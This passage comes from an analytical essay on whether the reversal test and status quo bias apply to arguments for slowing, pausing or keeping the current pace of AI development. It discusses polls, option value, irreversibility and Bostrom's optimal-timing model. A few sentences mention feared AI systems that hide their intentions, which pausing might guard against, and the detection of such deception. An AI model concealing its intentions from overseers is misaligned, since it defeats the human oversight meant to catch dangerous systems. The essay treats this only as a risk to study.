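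Belrose's premise also needs support. Governments seldom pause a technology, but that is itself a fact about the status quo. It justifies a presumption against pausing AI only if the habit has served people well and AI is enough like the technologies governments left alone. An advocate of a pause could also appeal to custom to put the burden of proof on developers, since people usually expect the maker of a new drug to show that it is safe before selling it.

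### What the public thinks of the pace

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Caroline Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders put the share who answered "about right" at 27%. Among Democrats 76% said "too quickly", compared with 54% of Republicans.

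These figures make it hard to attribute the public's worries to status quo bias, because almost three quarters of the respondents want a different rate of progress from the present one. Only the 27% who answered "about right" might need to explain why the present rate is best, and not all of them do. The pollsters did not ask whether a slightly slower or faster pace would be worse, and some people probably say "about right" when they have no strong opinion.

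Even given these figures, some of the 64% may still be biased toward the status quo. Someone may want AI to slow down because she is attached to the world as it is, with its current jobs and schools. That attachment concerns the level of AI, and the question was about speed, so her answer does not reveal it. Detecting it would require asking whether she would also like today's systems withdrawn, and why or why not.

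An experiment could test whether status quo bias helps explain why 27% called the pace "about right". Researchers could adapt Samuelson and Zeckhauser's question about the water commissioner, giving everyone the same facts about AI's benefits and dangers but telling some people that the index in the table is rising by 5 points a year, others 10 and others 20. If about the same proportion in every group called the pace "about right", many of them would be endorsing whatever pace they believed was current.

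### The date

Nobody can observe when a capability would arrive if people changed nothing. They can only forecast it, and the forecasts change. *Pause For Thought* describes an online tool that, in 2023, put the "singularity" (roughly, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control) in 2040. The latest date the tool would give, on the assumption that people were starved of computing power, was 2070. Someone who wanted to keep the date unchanged would first have to say which forecast they meant.

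Hardly anyone argues that powerful AI should arrive exactly when it is expected to. That would be an odd belief, because the expected date depends on chip factories, investors and competition between companies, none of which was arranged to produce the best date. Amodei wants it to arrive later. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. *Pause For Thought* also favours a date late enough to make AI safer, but warns that AI might then never arrive. It puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI will end in catastrophe or severe decline within a century at over 50%. It therefore favours short, carefully timed pauses and opposes a permanent stop.

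Date and rate can also change separately. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. If work then continues at its previous speed, all later milestones also arrive six weeks late, but the rate is unchanged. If the company catches up, the rate rises for a while and the later dates hardly move. Halving the rate delays later milestones more than earlier ones. In the table, it postpones an index of 110 by one year and an index of 150 by five.

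Different AI capabilities also arrive at different times. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and a family in that position has good reason to want medical progress sooner. Eth says that nearly everyone who signed the July statement wants better doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027. Someone who wants cures earlier and automated AI research later wants two changes, and a critic who asks her only about "AI" will miss both.

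### Which parameter to ask about

The same person can owe an explanation on one parameter and not on another, as the positions described above show:

| Position | Level | Rate | Date of very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now, but keep existing systems | Owes an explanation | Wants it lower | Wants it later or never |
| Go back to before GPT-4 | Wants it lower | Wants it lower | Wants it later or never |
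| Slow down without stopping | Accepts a rise | Wants it lower | Wants it later |
| Hold today's rate | Accepts a rise | Owes an explanation | Wants it later, if the rate would otherwise rise |
| Go faster | Wants it higher | Wants it higher | Wants it earlier |
| Build the tools to slow down if necessary | No judgement | No judgement | No judgement |

Both sides can exploit the difference between the level of AI capability and its rate of change. A critic of a halt can apply the test only to the level, so that the advocate has to explain why it should stay where it is. The advocate can reply that she wants an enormous change in the rate, so she obviously has no status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord's examples seldom raise this difficulty, because average intelligence and height change too slowly for anyone to confuse the level with the rate.

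The fairest choice is the parameter that the person's reason is about. If she says that nobody understands systems more capable than today's, she is talking about the level of capability, and she should say whether people understand today's systems. If she says that schools and courts cannot adapt in time, she is talking about the rate of progress. If she wants to wait for a treaty that diplomats expect to finish in 2030, she is talking about a date, and the speed of progress doesn't matter to her as long as the treaty comes first.

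Sometimes the reason concerns a relation between two quantities. Amodei wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks "has time to keep up". He is worried about the gap between capabilities and safety work, which people could also narrow by doing the safety work faster. Someone with this view can say that today's rate is too high for today's safety research without claiming that any rate is best in itself. Nordmann's objection about separate parameters made the same point about human abilities.

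A person may also want to change the pace of AI progress while keeping other things the same. Amodei hopes that companies can slow down together without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf remarks that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A slowdown that keeps every company in its present place would suit the leader very well. Karpf uses "status quo" for the unregulated race between a few companies, which he calls "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Amodei's proposal would change the status quo in that sense, but would preserve it if the term refers to the ranking of the companies.

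The legislator wants to wait five years because she expects people to know more by then about how to control AI. Her argument is about timing, but her opponent has asked her about the level of AI capability. She can answer that she would keep today's systems because people have learned to live with them, and that her case for waiting would be the same if they were somewhat more or less capable. Her opponent wants development to continue at its usual speed. If he thinks a faster pace would be better still, he has nothing to explain under the reversal test. But if he would oppose a law to speed AI up as firmly as he opposes her delay, he needs to explain why the companies happen to be moving at the right speed, and his explanation may be harder to give than hers.

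## Does the wish to keep options open justify a slow or unchanged pace?

The legislator who wants to wait five years and the opponent who wants development to carry on as usual could both say they are keeping options open. Someone who says this about AI may mean that slower progress leaves people more choices than faster progress, that the present pace leaves them the most, or that people should stop at the present level because they can always end a wait but can't undo an advance. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the reversal test is a problem for only some of them.

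Several recent writers who mention options make none of these claims. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask humanity to "preserve the option to halt". They mean that governments should build an "Off Switch", the monitoring, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a halt that might last decades, but they think people who disagree with them about the danger should support the switch too. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark want people to be able to slow or pause the development of frontier AI if they choose to. Like the employees' statement of July 2026, these are requests for the ability to slow or stop development, and people can have that ability even while development is fast.

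### "Slower keeps more open"

Anyone who believes that rapid progress closes options wants the rate of progress to fall, so the reversal test doesn't require her to defend the current rate. But she does have to explain how speed closes options. Barnett and Scher point out that a coordinated pause gets harder as more companies and countries become able to build frontier AI. If rapid progress spreads that ability before governments have any means of stopping, they may lose the option to stop.

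Slowing down does not automatically prevent this. In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He also cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition and similar tasks halved about every nine months. If both trends applied to a system that costs $100 million to train, someone could train an equally capable one five years later for about $250,000. A limit on the size of training runs would not stop researchers from finding better methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes restricting AI research as well as hardware, a much more intrusive policy.

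The claim also sets no limit on how far to slow down. If slowing progress by a tenth keeps more options open, slowing it by a fifth should keep still more open, and the same reasoning leads to a halt and then to withdrawing the systems people already use. An advocate who wants to stop short of that has to say at what speed further slowing would close as many options as it opened. Matthew Barnett gives a general reason to expect such a point, which is that extra time for safety research, philosophy and policy becomes less valuable as a pause grows longer, while the drawbacks of the pause may grow.

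Supporters of "Plan A", a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together, have chosen a surprisingly high speed. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast about the plan, describe one of its aims as "keeping the whole thing reversible". Yet economic growth would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. The plan is slow only compared with what its supporters expect without it. They need a reason to think that people could still change course at that speed, and that half the speed would not be better.

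It also matters who slows down. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence, with a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Slowing down together keeps far more options open than racing. But if your country slows down while the rival rushes ahead, it faces a 60% risk rather than 50%, and loses its say in what happens afterwards. Carlsmith uses the example to make a hopeful point, that a country that expects its rival to go slowly may have good reason to do the same. Still, slowing down by agreement may keep more options open even if slowing down alone does not.

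### "The present pace keeps most open"

Anyone who claims that the present pace of AI progress keeps the most options open has to explain why both faster and slower progress would leave people with fewer choices. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) comes close to such an explanation, though it does not say that the present pace is best. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now, while spending almost without limit on the expertise, legal powers and information that regulators may need later. They would accept a 95% chance that the money spent on a particular measure is wasted, because so much depends on the outcome.

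One of their reasons is the danger of acting too early. Governments are bad at predicting technology, and the rules they make are hard to change afterwards. For example, the US Congress passed a law about home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. Their other reason is the danger of being unprepared. It takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so a government that begins only when the risks are obvious will probably be too late.

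These are reasons to fear both a badly designed law and a sudden acceleration, but they do not show that today's pace is better than one a fifth slower. If a shortage of chips slowed AI progress by a fifth without any new law, governments would not be stuck with a bad rule and would have more time to recruit. Anthropic similarly says that, of the three futures it considers, the one in which AI progress stalls by itself would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

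Winter and Bullock might regret the shortage for a different reason, since they think new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. But that is a reason to want AI sooner, so it would also support speeding up. Their argument is mainly about what governments should do, and they can make it without defending the present pace. Someone who defends that pace by appealing to option value needs evidence about small changes, for instance that regulators can barely keep up at today's speed and that a slightly slower American industry would lose its lead. She would also have to explain why both limits happen to be so close to the speed at which companies already move.

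### "Advances cannot be undone, and waiting can"

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people should not build AI that is highly autonomous, able to do almost anything, and at least as capable as top humans. Aguirre allows that people may choose to build it eventually, once they understand it well enough and can govern it, but argues that they should make such an "irreversible decision" deliberately instead of being pushed into it by a race between companies and countries.

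The legislator relies on the same asymmetry. If people wait and turn out to have been too cautious, they can still build the system, but a decision to build it may be irreversible. Like someone who gives the reply from risk, she does not have to believe that the present level of AI is a local optimum.

But the asymmetry explains only why the legislator opposes a higher level, not why she also opposes a lower one, since withdrawing a system can be temporary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models came back after export controls had made them unavailable for several weeks. If she cared only about being able to change course later, she should want to withdraw today's systems too, since companies could switch them on again. She needs a separate reason to keep them, though an ordinary one is enough, such as that people find them useful and have had time to discover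 their faults.

The suspension also shows that some advances are easier to undo than others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download, it can't recall them. Researchers will also still know how they trained the model. How easily an advance can be undone therefore depends partly on how it is released. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models could keep some options open without changing the pace, though it would not help if a model caused the damage before its release.

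### Would a freeze in 2019 have been right?

In 2019 one of the most capable language models was OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent. People could have delayed inventing anything better, but they could not have undone the invention afterward. If that asymmetry were enough to justify a freeze, they should have stopped at GPT-2 and at every earlier level, including the first computers.

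The same problem will arise when the legislator's five years are over, because the next advance will be just as hard to undo and another five years of waiting will still be possible. A government that always reasons this way will never build anything. In the valley example, never building was worth 0, because the option to build has no value to a government that would not build under any circumstances. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) mentions an objection of this kind, the question of whether people should never build powerful AI "and die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". Grace, who thinks slowing down deserves serious consideration, suspects that many people treat any delay that can't last forever as if it were no delay at all. This is a fair complaint about people who dismiss short delays, but anyone who wants a limited delay needs a reason for it that will eventually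 stop applying.

Some people would accept that a freeze in 2019 would have been right. It would have given governments years to negotiate a treaty while few companies could build advanced models. But if Belrose and Amodei are right about how little researchers could learn from early models, researchers would have learned little during the freeze about controlling powerful AI. People would also have gone without the benefits of the AI developed since.

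Whether it was reasonable to continue in 2019 depends on what people then had reason to expect from the next step, not on whether a catastrophe followed. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still taken a foolish risk. A defender of stopping now can reasonably reply that the danger is much greater at today's level than it was in 2019, and that people can also learn more by waiting. The losses from delay may differ as well.

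A simplified calculation shows how these differences matter. Suppose the next step could cause an irreversible loss of 10,000 units. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the chance of that loss, multiplied by its size and by the share of the risk that a year's work would remove, comes to more than the cost of the delay. The figures are made up:

| Situation | Chance of the loss | Share of the risk removed in a year | Benefit of waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
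|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.001% | 10% | 0.01 | 2 | Go on |
| Today | 1% | 20% | 20 | 10 | Wait |
| Today, if waiting teaches little | 1% | 2% | 2 | 10 | Go on |

The loss is equally irreversible in all three rows, so irreversibility does not explain why the answers differ. A defender who relies on this reply has to provide evidence about the other quantities. Otherwise she could choose whatever figures made the present level look like the right place to stop.

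Evidence about danger should come from a test that would have let people continue in 2019. For example, the defender could name in advance an ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without help, that GPT-2 obviously lacked and that current systems have or nearly have. This is difficult because no one can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats this uncertainty as a reason for conservative limits, so that people stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. But people could predict no better in 2019, and a conservative enough limit would have stopped them then. So the defender has to show that GPT-2 was so far from any dangerous ability that even a poor forecaster could have ruled out danger from the next step.

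Anthropic describes an April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much they could close the gap between the strong model's performance when trained by a weak supervisor and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. AI agents that proposed and ran their own experiments closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, no system in 2019 could have done this work, so people may well learn more from a year at today's level of AI than from a year at the 2019 level.

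The experiment also supports an argument for a faster pace. If more capable systems do better safety research, people might learn still faster at the next level of capability. Anyone defending a slow or unchanged pace has to show that researchers still have plenty to learn from the systems they have, and that learning faster at the next level would not be worth the danger of going there.

People lose less from delay if existing systems can still provide many of the benefits. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities never advance again, because most organisations are only beginning to use what exists. In its first weeks, a project using the Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Aguirre argues more generally that AI tools that remain under people's control can provide the good things people want. Aguirre would let those tools improve,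 and so proposes limiting a dangerous combination of abilities instead of freezing AI at today's level. Estimating what people would lose from a freeze requires separating the benefits that need more capable systems from those that people could get by using present systems better.

The evidence must also show when waiting should end. Barnett and Scher would continue their halt until researchers had robust solutions to the technical problems, but they admit that nobody yet knows what all those problems are. Anthropic thinks a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The legislator has named only a date. If she expects people to know more in five years, she should say which discoveries would make her vote to go ahead.

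### What delay can close

A critic can reply that waiting closes options too. A patient who dies of a disease two years before AI helps researchers find a cure has no choices left. To show that restraint is common, Grace lists many technologies that people have held back. One example is vaccines against strep A. The US drug regulator banned human trials of them from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. The case also illustrates the harm that waiting may do. The ban was reversible, and the regulator eventually lifted it, but if a vaccine would have worked, that came too late for the people who died in the meantime.

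Restraints can also outlast their purpose. Matthew Barnett gives the example of Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power in 2011 for a planned three months, a suspension that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. He expects a pause in AI development to continue by default. People would have to prove that a new system was safe, but the systems they fear most might hide their intentions. Lifting the pause could also cause the sudden jump in capability that Belrose feared, and the longer governments waited, the more frightening that jump would become.

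Some pauses have been short, such as scientists' 1974 moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA. A restraint can also last a long time and still serve its purpose. A moratorium on testing nuclear weapons above ground began in 1958 and led to a treaty in 1963, and few people wish the tests had resumed permanently.

Matthew Barnett's more serious fear is that a very long pause would require something like a world government with intrusive surveillance. People who lived under it for generations might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. If he is right, status quo bias would help keep the pause in place. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who support a halt, also recognise a danger of this kind. They rate the risk of a bad permanent outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as "mid" under their own plan, but as high if the US government races to build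 advanced AI and control it worldwide.

A pause may also do harm if it collapses. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the concern that if an agreement to slow down broke apart, the resulting race to superintelligence would be much faster than if nobody had made the agreement. How much this matters depends on the danger of having no agreement. If a rapid acceleration is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk is 10% and no rapid acceleration would otherwise happen, a failed agreement could cause one. Someone who wants to slow down to keep options open therefore has to consider what options people would have if the agreement failed.

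The usual answer to this list is that extinction closes every option because it leaves nobody to correct the mistake, whereas these losses leave some options open. If a vaccine comes late, the survivors can still use it. If a bad law lasts for thirty years, their children can repeal it.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, as Matthew Barnett summarises it, contains a very strong version of this answer. Bostrom grants that delaying technology does harm, especially to people now alive, but concludes that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of losing humanity's future by one percentage point. Barnett objects that this depends on several doubtful assumptions, including that people now alive can be replaced without serious moral loss and that a long delay would not change how valuable the eventual civilisation would be. The second assumption is an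 odd one for anyone who worries that AI will have the wrong values.

The answer does not depend on those assumptions. Someone who cares only about people now alive also loses everything if they all die, although she will want a larger reduction in risk for each year of delay. But the answer supports slowing down only if that makes extinction less likely. A permanent dictatorship or an endless ban might also leave people with almost no choices, and a civilisation that waited for centuries would still face other dangers. So the answer is a good reason to give extinction far more weight than a late cure or a bad law, but it does not show that every delay keeps more options open than it closes.

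### Reversible in what respect?

Suppose the legislature delays a new AI system by one year and then allows it. The companies can still build the system, but some people have taken different jobs and met different partners because of the delay. Even small changes in when couples conceive lead to different children being born, who later have children of their own. After a century, the population may consist largely of people who would never have existed without the delay. Going ahead also affects who is born, so neither choice leaves the future unchanged.

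The philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses this kind of ignorance about long-run effects in *Cluelessness* (2016). Sometimes we have no more reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one choice than the other. A driver who stops to let somebody cross the road may change who is born next year, which could mean a future tyrant or a future doctor, but the same is true if she drives on. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it need not trouble us, because the unknown effects cancel out in expectation.

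Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with, because we have systematic reasons to expect large effects in both directions but can't tell how to weigh them. One of Greaves's examples is giving to charities that save lives. Saving children affects the size of the population, which may have good or bad consequences long afterwards. The pace of AI progress also looks like a case of complex cluelessness. A five-year delay might give researchers enough time to prevent a disaster, or it might let an authoritarian government take the lead, and our uncertainty about both possibilities does not make them cancel out.

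If every choice changes who lives and what follows, nobody can defend waiting by saying that it is "reversible" without naming a respect. Each of the courses in this debate can be undone in some respects and not in others:

| Course | What people could undo later | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a model from a company's own computers | Access to the model | What users have already done with it |
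| Publish a model's weights | Almost nothing about access | The spread of copies |
| Delay the next model by law | The law, if lawmakers are willing | Deaths that the model would have helped prevent |
| Slow down while a rival does not | The decision to slow down | The rival's lead, perhaps |

Waiting can have option value even if it also changes other things. In the valley example, different children would be born depending on whether the government waited for the botanists, but the survey would still be worth having because the government could act on the results. Effects on which children are born matter to this comparison only if there is some reason to expect them to favour building or waiting.

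The argument for waiting is weaker under complex cluelessness, unless people will soon know more about the distant future. Suppose the legislator waits because she can't tell whether powerful AI would be good for humanity over the next thousand years. Quasi-option value comes only from information that might change the decision, so if she will be just as unable to tell in five years, waiting won't help her with that question. The delay would also have long-run effects that she can't weigh, so she can't treat it as the neutral choice.

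The argument for delay is stronger when it identifies a step that people can't undo and something they might learn before they have to decide whether to take it. For example, in five years researchers might find out whether they can detect an AI system that hides its intentions. Waiting until then keeps open the option of never building such a system while nobody can detect its deception. Supporters of Plan A need to be equally specific about which options it keeps open. In a country where 8% of adults had paid work, people might still be able to shut down every dangerous AI system, but doing so would hardly restore the old economy.

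## What would it take to show that one pace is best?

Someone who thinks that an earlier date and a later date would both be worse can defend that view with a model that estimates what people gain and lose by moving the date each way. Nick Bostrom built such a model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), twenty years after he and Ord proposed the reversal test. Bostrom asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence if the only aim is to give those now alive the longest and best lives they can expect, which is a person-affecting standard. He leaves the interests of future generations, which were central to *Astronomical Waste*, for later work.

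Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who will die fairly soon without a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Suppose people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, but a failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives the longer life expectancy whenever the chance of failure is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. In a reply to a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that this makes such a risk acceptable, because the calculation leaves out so much. Most obviously, it leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the launch safer.

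### How to find the best delay

In Bostrom's basic model, each person's yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch. If the launch succeeds, the rate falls to m₁ = 1/1400, roughly the rate among healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. A launch today would fail with probability p₀. Safety research lowers that probability at a continuous rate r, so it is p₀e^(−rt) after t years. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

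A person's expected remaining years of life, if the launch happens after t years, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. At the best date, waiting a moment longer gains as much as it loses. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives

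p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With these figures the right-hand side is 18.6%. People should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to 18.6% and then launch. Solving for t gives

best delay = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)).

If the quantity inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough, and the best delay is zero.

A rough calculation of what one year's wait does to a person's chance of living to see a successful launch shows why the answers differ so much:

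| Risk today | Gain from a safer launch | Loss because she may die first | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 2.4 points | None |
| 20% | 2 points | 2 points | 8 months |
| 50% | 5 points | 1.3 points | 9.4 years |

With a 50% risk, launching immediately gives 700 expected years of life, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. Waiting 8 years gives about 907, and waiting 11 years gives about 906. So even someone who has shown that one date is best may have little reason to reject dates a year or two away.

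One reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary. But changing it has little effect. If success brought a million years of life, the risk at which people should launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The death rate before the launch matters much more. Someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of 48%, compared with only 13% for someone with 60 years left. Starting from a risk of 50%, the best delay is about four months for the first person and nearly 13 years for the second. The best date on average can therefore be bad for most people. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

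The best delay is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. With a risk of 50%, people should launch at once if research removes only 1% of the risk each year, because waiting achieves so little. If it removes 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years, by which time most of the risk is gone.

Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another. Future years count for less (by 3% a year), life after a successful launch is twice as good, and each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. The table shows the best delay in two cases:

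| Version of the model | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Future years count for less | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life is also twice as good after success | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Extra years also lose value | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Someone defending a particular date would have a fairly strong argument in the first case. In the second, the answer depends mostly on how much she values the distant future.

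### Could the default date be the best one?

The default date is when the launch would happen if nobody tried to change the timing. It doesn't appear in the formula, so if the best delay is 9.4 years, the default is best only if it happens to be 9.4 years away.

The rarity of local optima is no argument against a best delay of zero, because nobody can launch a system in the past and so zero is the end of the range. Someone who says "as soon as possible" can explain why they reject both a later date and an earlier one. But this defends the default only if developers are already going as fast as they can. If they could go faster, it is an argument for speeding up.

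Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods. The first lasts until developers have a system they could launch, and the second is a deliberate pause before they release it widely. He assumes that safety research removes 5% or 10% of the risk each year in the first period. Research speeds up when the pause begins, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. It then removes risk at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

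Bostrom works out the best pause for eight versions of this schedule and seven levels of risk, or 56 combinations. The best pause is zero in 12 of them, and in 32 it ends exactly when safety research is about to slow down. The basic formula helps to explain why. While research removes 25% of the risk each year, people should keep waiting unless the risk is below about 8%. Once it removes only 5%, they should launch if the risk is below about 32%. Anyone facing a risk between those figures should therefore launch at the moment of the slowdown. This local optimum is not a coincidence, because the change in the pace of research explains it. The legislator would likewise have a reason for choosing five years if she could show that researchers will learn quickly for five years and slowly afterwards.

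Bostrom also lets people shorten the first period. Among the 42 combinations in which it would otherwise last at least five years, the best launch date is earlier than the default in 34 and later in seven. It matches the default in only one, where the risk starts at 95% and safety research removes 5% of it a year in the first period. There, the best date is ten years from now whether the default is five, ten or twenty years away, so it matches only because one of Bostrom's schedules happens to have a default of ten years.

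If the risk starts at 50% on the same schedule, people should build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Nobody can build superintelligence immediately, though. The calculation also assumes that rushing to build the system doesn't change the starting risk, which someone who fears a race would dispute. But even on Bostrom's assumptions, the model favours going as fast as possible in the first period and then usually stopping for a while, so it doesn't support the present speed of development.

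### A rule instead of a date

If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, people shouldn't fix the date in advance, because they can learn more before taking an irreversible step. In Bostrom's example, the system's starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and its chance of failing the test equals the risk that remains.

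By the first test, about ten weeks into the pause, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A careful observer should then lower her estimate to about 24% if the system passes, or raise it to about 64% if it fails. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, which tends to fail repeatedly, but they can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. Bostrom calculates that the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures. On average, this does better than any fixed launch date, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

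Someone with a policy like this has to defend the rule, but not a particular date. She has to say how much risk she would accept at launch and why neither more nor less would be better. If a critic asks whether the launch should come earlier or later, she can say that it depends on tests nobody has run yet.

### Nobody controls the date

Bostrom warns that these models treat timing as if somebody could set it directly. In practice people can change it only through laws, treaties and the decisions of individual companies, which also have other effects. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. A pause that exempts national security may move AI development into military programmes. Bostrom is more favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor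 catches up. But he notes that the present lead is only a few months.

A reader raised a different worry, that a model which counts only the living might give the same answer every year. If it recommends waiting three years now, it might recommend another three years when people ask again next year, and they would never launch. The basic model avoids this because a year of safety research brings the risk a year closer to 18.6%, which shortens the remaining delay by one year. A government that followed the formula would therefore eventually stop waiting, but real governments might not follow it. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, and points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

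### The people the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the attitude behind the paper reckless. His main objection is that it ignores future generations, which many living people, including him, care about. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but only among those already alive, and he thinks those effects roughly cancel out. For example, grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

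Even a modest concern for later generations makes the preferred delay much longer. One reader reprogrammed the basic model to find how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. That would reduce the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%, and people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

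Suppose people care only about whether humanity survives. What counts against waiting is then no longer each person's 2.5% chance of dying in a given year. It is the chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. People should launch when another year of safety research would add no more to humanity's chance of survival than a year of other dangers would take away. Bostrom credits a similar rule to Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If those other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year (a made-up figure) and safety research keeps removing 10% of the AI risk each year, people should wait until the AI risk is below 1%:

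| Risk today | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |

Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept even higher risks. The people who decide when to launch may therefore prefer an earlier date than humanity should, even if they agree with everyone else about the dangers.

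Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's standard reflects what living people want for themselves. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Calculating the best date can't settle whether that consent is needed, since people can have a right to refuse an operation that would do them good. The reversal test can't settle it either, because it concerns only consequences.

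Finally, Häggström accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that readers will take as a case for speed, while leaving himself able to tell critics that he was only working out what one standard implies. Bostrom does write that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, but he also offers his slogan as a possible practical conclusion, so the complaint is partly fair. It doesn't affect the mathematics, which anyone can redo with a different standard.

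### Models with other aims

Some economists have asked related questions with future generations or the whole economy in mind. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. In one version, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same chance of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds as much to welfare as the last, growth may justify the risk for a long time. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, all future doublings together add only twice as much as the first, and the planner should stop much sooner. The planner can accept far more total risk if AI also makes people live longer.

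Tom Houlden extended Jones's model by letting a pause improve safety. He later reported, in a correction to his 2024 essay *‘The AI Dilemma’*, that the computer program had found local optima instead of the best pause overall. With the error fixed, some pauses were worth making after all. A modeller who compares a plan only with similar plans can miss a much better one that differs more, and so can someone who applies the reversal test only to small changes.

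Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly businesses should adopt a technology that might do serious harm, when society learns about the danger over time and may find adoption hard to reverse. They conclude that adoption should begin slowly and accelerate, so someone who defends a single speed for the next twenty years would have to explain why learning should make no difference. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it *more slowly*. They also find that businesses left to themselves will not adopt at the best pace if they ignore some of the harm they do to others, which is a direct reason to doubt that the default pace is right.

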